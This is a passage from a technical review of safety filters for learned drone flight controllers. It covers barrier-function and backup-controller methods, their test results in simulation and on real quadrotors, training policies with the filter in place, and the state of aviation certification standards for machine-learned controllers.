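| 20 m | 0 | −10 m/s² (full braking) |

If the policy commands full acceleration throughout, the filter starts to reduce it at 40 m. A larger $\alpha$ makes the filter intervene later and more abruptly. With $\alpha = 10$, the filter would not act until 24 m.

In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) count a state as safe only if at least one simulated emergency maneuver avoids a collision within the limits of the actuators. Distance from the wall would not work as a barrier function by itself, because a drone 5 m from the wall at 20 m/s can no longer stop. They tested their method on simulated race cars. A filter built on a simplified model of the car left 29 to 35 percent of runs unsafe, because its safety guarantee applied only to the simplified model. Their own filter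 used a model learned from data. On 200 new layouts at 4 m/s, the planner had 12 unsafe runs without this filter and none with it, and the car succeeded equally often.

The example also assumes that the drone can brake at once. A real quadrotor has to tilt backward first. Torque from the motors changes its rotation rate, then its attitude, then its velocity and finally its position. Some recent filters account for all four stages.

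### Tests on real quadrotors

The fastest of these demonstrations came early and used a human pilot. Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, put a filter on a 10-gram microcontroller to keep a racing drone inside an invisible box. The filter simulates a stop from the current state, takes the smallest margin along the way as $h$, and blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

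$$u = \lambda\,u_{\text{pilot}} + (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = 1 - e^{-\beta h/v_\perp}$$

where $v_\perp$ is the speed toward the boundary and $\beta$ sets how early the backup gains influence. In one test the pilot reached 104 km/h and tried to fly through the boundary. The drone began to brake 15 m away and stopped 1.7 m short, which implies an average deceleration of about 3 g. In another, it fell from 70 m without any command from the pilot and stopped 1.8 m above the ground.

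The box was empty, unlike a race track, which has gates inside it. Tests among obstacles have been slower. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a drone with a target speed of 1 m/s flew through a cluttered hallway and hovered when it reached a dead end. The combined barrier value dipped slightly below zero at times, which the researchers attributed to model errors and changing observations, but the drone met all the original constraints. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports three flights along a 5.5 m course with nine obstacles. The filter used motion capture and corrected an MPC's commands 250 times a second.

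Delay limits how far such results apply to racing. *FastBridge* (2026) describes four collision-free flights in which the drone stayed at least 17 cm from obstacles. The typical command was 82 ms old, and the oldest was 153 ms old. At 20 m/s, a drone travels 1.6 m in 82 ms and 3.1 m in 153 ms.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learned policy that flew from depth images, with a filter that corrected its commands using the nearest obstacle point. The real drone reached 7.5 m/s in a forest. Indoors, they flew it ten times at each of three speeds in each of four layouts. At 7 m/s, it succeeded every time in the two easier layouts, and nine and eight times out of ten in the two harder ones.

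They measured the filter's own contribution only in simulation, with 400 runs for each entry.

| Target speed | Success without filter | Success with filter | Average speed without filter | Average speed with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 84.5% | 88.75% | 3.03 m/s | 3.00 m/s |
| 5 m/s | 94% | 100% | 4.99 m/s | 4.90 m/s |
| 7 m/s | 52.25% | 75% | 6.99 m/s | 6.79 m/s |
| 9 m/s | 37.25% | 47.5% | 8.70 m/s | 9.00 m/s |

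The filter helped at every speed and barely slowed the drone. But it did not guarantee safety, although Zhang and colleagues write that it projects commands onto a "provably safe set." At 9 m/s, more than half the runs still failed. One likely reason is that the published optimization has no limit on acceleration, so the filter can command braking that the drone cannot deliver. A filter that accounted for the motors' limits would probably have had to slow the drone down. At 3 m/s, some runs failed because the drone got stuck, not because it collided with something.

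### The cost at racing speed

Stopping distance grows with the square of speed. MonoRace's maximum thrust is about six times its weight, so in level flight it could brake at up to 58 m/s². From its top speed of 28.2 m/s, it would need about 7 m to stop, plus 2.8 m for every tenth of a second it takes to tilt backward. From half that speed, it would need 1.7 m, plus 1.4 m per tenth of a second. A fast racing line takes the drone toward walls and gate frames that it could no longer avoid by braking, so the line is safe only because the drone turns before it reaches them.

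A filter with a braking backup doesn't account for a turn the policy is about to make. Kim and colleagues identify this as a general source of conservatism, since many filters evaluate a state by what the backup could do from it and may override a policy that would have stayed safe. Model predictive shielding simulates one step of the policy followed by the backup, and switches to the backup if the result is unsafe. Gatekeeper also tries later switching times, so it lets the policy continue if the policy is about to turn away from a wall and the backup could take over after the turn. This method suits learned policies because the filter can run the network in its own simulation. But the simulated turn has to match the real one, and models are least accurate when a drone is near its limits.

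*Winning a Won Game* (2026) measures how much a cautious filter can slow a car in simulated racing. It compares a filter that only avoids failure with one that also tries to gain the lead and keep it. In 1,000 races each, both kept the car safe about 98 percent of the time. Two laps took 111.4 s with the first filter and 97.4 s with the second, because the first often left the car stuck behind a slower opponent. Both cars had a filter, so the 14 percent difference reflects the filter's design, and the slowdown compared with using no filter could be larger.

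There is evidence that safeguards can also affect a quadrotor's path. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated drone had to fly a loop below a ceiling. Several methods kept it safe in every test but limited it to a smaller or less suitable set of states, so the policy had to cut the loop short.

### Better backups

One remedy is a backup that can recover from more states. In the same experiment, a learned backup could recover from 84 percent of the tested states, compared with 60 percent for a hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, the share rose from 35.5 to 69.3 percent. The learned backup also let the drone follow the loop more closely than the other methods that were safe in every test.

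A network can serve as the backup without proof that all its recoveries work, if a filter simulates each recovery before relying on it. The filter needs an accurate model and a final condition, such as hover, that a verified controller can hold.

A filter can also choose among several backups. In *Policy Library CBF* (2026), a real quadrotor simulated a library of backups 1.5 seconds ahead while flying among 10 or 12 virtual moving obstacles. At one moment it selected a climb as its fallback, an option it would not have had if braking were its only backup. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) enlarges the safe set during flight, but so far only for a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane. For racing, the most useful backup might keep flying the course at a safer pace. *FastBridge* lists a backup that preserves speed as future work.

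*Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) restricts the policy to selecting among controllers that engineers have already certified, so every choice it can make is safe under the model and needs no correction. The paper demonstrates this on a hovering task. A racing policy restricted in this way could fly no faster than the certified controllers allow.

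### Training with the filter in place

A policy trained without its safety filter may keep choosing actions that the filter has to correct. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained policies with the filter active, subtracted a penalty from the reward for each correction, and started every flight from a safe state. The filter used an MPC to check that a safe continuation existed. The table gives average scores, out of a possible 250, for following a figure eight in simulation.

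| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, moderate penalty for corrections | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty ten times larger | 211 | 211 |

Adding the filter after training lowered the score by about 10 percent, and training with the filter recovered more than half of that loss. Some loss was unavoidable because the figure eight extended past the position limits and required about 2.5 m/s along its longest axis, where the limit was 2 m/s.

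With a moderate penalty (second row), the policy came to depend on the filter and was almost useless without it. The larger penalty removed most of this dependence and lowered the score slightly, but the policy still broke the limits when the filter was off.

On a real Crazyflie, with five flights per policy, training with the filter raised the score from 264 to 316 out of 375. A policy trained without the filter, but with a penalty for breaking the limits, scored 312. In real flight, the penalty therefore gave most of the benefit of training with the filter.

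Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) also had mixed results in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*. They trained a network to imitate an MPC in simulated mazes and built a filter into its last layers, either during training or afterwards. With 10,000 training examples, the drone reached its goal in 102 of 108 flights when they trained the network with the filter and in 60 when they added the filter afterwards. With 20,000 examples, training with the filter did worse, with 90 successful flights against 102.

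No filtered flight in these tests touched a wall, and the flights that missed their goal ran out of time. In one of them, the network kept outputting forward commands, the filter kept reducing them to zero, and the drone stayed in place. Ajeyemi and colleagues describe such unwanted resting points as a known side effect of barrier filters. Even after training on the full data set, the filter changed about two fifths of the commands. Many of those commands may have been harmless, because the filter's safety test is stricter than necessary.

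### What the filter has to know

Each of these filters depends on a model of the drone. In simulations by Findeisen and colleagues, wind pushed some drones outside the allowed region even though the filter had approved every command, because the guarantee covers only the motion the model predicts. *LBA-CBF* (2026) tries to keep the model current by comparing 250,000 possible horizontal forces with the drone's latest motion. Its filter kept a real Crazyflie safe while a payload swung beneath it.

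A filter also needs an accurate estimate of the drone's position. Several of the real tests used motion capture, which a drone outside the laboratory doesn't have. A filter that used MonoRace's position estimate while the accelerometer was saturated would have miscalculated the drone's distance from the gate frame and could have let through the command that caused the crash. To protect against such faults, the filter needs a separate source of information or a check on the estimate, like the one the Delft team added after its crashes.

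### Why software assurance does not fit trained weights

Aviation authorities must decide how much evidence to require before a learned controller may fly near people. For conventional software, the main standard is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. The developer writes requirements, refines them into more detailed ones and links each to the code that implements it. Reviewers also trace the code back to the requirements to check that all of it has a purpose. For the most critical functions, tests must exercise every decision in the code.

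A neural network can meet these demands without giving the assurance they are meant to provide. The program that runs MonoRace's network mostly multiplies and adds numbers in a few loops, so a handful of inputs could exercise all of its code. But the network's behavior depends on about 10,000 weights, which the program reads as data. No particular weight corresponds to a requirement such as "stay 20 cm from the gate frame", and a reviewer can't tell whether an individual weight is right. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes this as the difference between functions inferred from data and functions hard-coded from requirements.

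The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes "learning assurance," which moves much of the evidence from the code to the training process. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that a model's behavior "cannot be separated from the data and learning process." The developer must define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the data represent them. They must also test how well the model generalizes and withstands disturbances, control changes to it, and monitor it in service.

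Reinforcement learning doesn't fit this scheme well, because a racing policy's data come from a simulator rather than a fixed set of labeled examples. An assessor would have to check whether the simulator covers worn propellers, weak batteries and bad position estimates, and MonoRace's simulator would have failed the check on position estimates.

### The standards in late 2026

EASA is still developing its framework for AI. Its March 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. An autonomous racing drone belongs to a higher level, in which people intervene little or not at all. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act, and in June 2026 it published a proposed third issue of its guidance. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports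 that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In September 2026 EASA still listed reinforcement learning among the emerging technologies for discussion at its annual AI conference.

SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe are writing a matching industry standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. Their joint committee began work in 2019. Its statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), sets out what a standard for machine learning would need. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. Committee slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) listed a publication target of June 2026, while EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, listed December 31, 2026. It is unclear whether the final text has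 appeared.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. The roadmap sets no requirements, but it favors starting with low-risk uses. It also separates systems that finish learning before they enter service, such as Swift and MonoRace, from those that continue to learn in operation. The policy of Ren and colleagues, which retrains during flight, belongs to the second group and would be harder to approve because the network changes after assessors have tested it.

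ASTM F3269, a standard practice published in 2017 and revised in 2021, follows the Simplex approach. It describes how a monitor and a recovery function can bound the behavior of a complex function that developers cannot fully assure by conventional means. This is probably the easiest route to certification for a learned flight controller, because conventional methods still work for the monitor and the recovery function. It still limits the quadrotor's speed, because the developer has to show that the monitor will switch to the recovery function while recovery is possible.

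### Which drones need approval

Many small drones never go through design certification. In the EU's "open" category, which covers drones under 25 kg flown within sight and no higher than 120 m, neither the drone nor the flight needs prior approval from an aviation authority. Manufacturers declare that new models meet product rules. Fully autonomous flight is not allowed in this category. Riskier flights need an authorization based on an assessment of the operation, and only the riskiest require the authority to examine or certify the design. US rules for small commercial drones also regulate the pilot and the operation, and do not require an airworthiness certificate. Aviation rules generally do not cover flights inside a closed building, which include most of the races and experiments with learned controllers.

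Learned controllers have reached open flight software before certification standards are complete. Neuroflight, a modified version of Betaflight, was an early example. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, now includes an experimental module in which a neural network replaces the normal chain of controllers. The pilot selects it as a flight mode and can switch back to a conventional one. Zhang and colleagues kept more of the conventional software. Their policy commanded only thrust and attitude, within set bounds, and PX4's own controller carried out those commands.

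Switching modes by hand is a form of Simplex with the pilot as the monitor. It works for a test at moderate speed with plenty of room. A drone at 20 m/s would travel about 4.4 m before the backup took over if its pilot had the roughly 220 ms delay of those who raced Swift. PX4 can also respond automatically when the drone tilts too far, but its default limit is 60 degrees, which a racing drone exceeds in normal flight.
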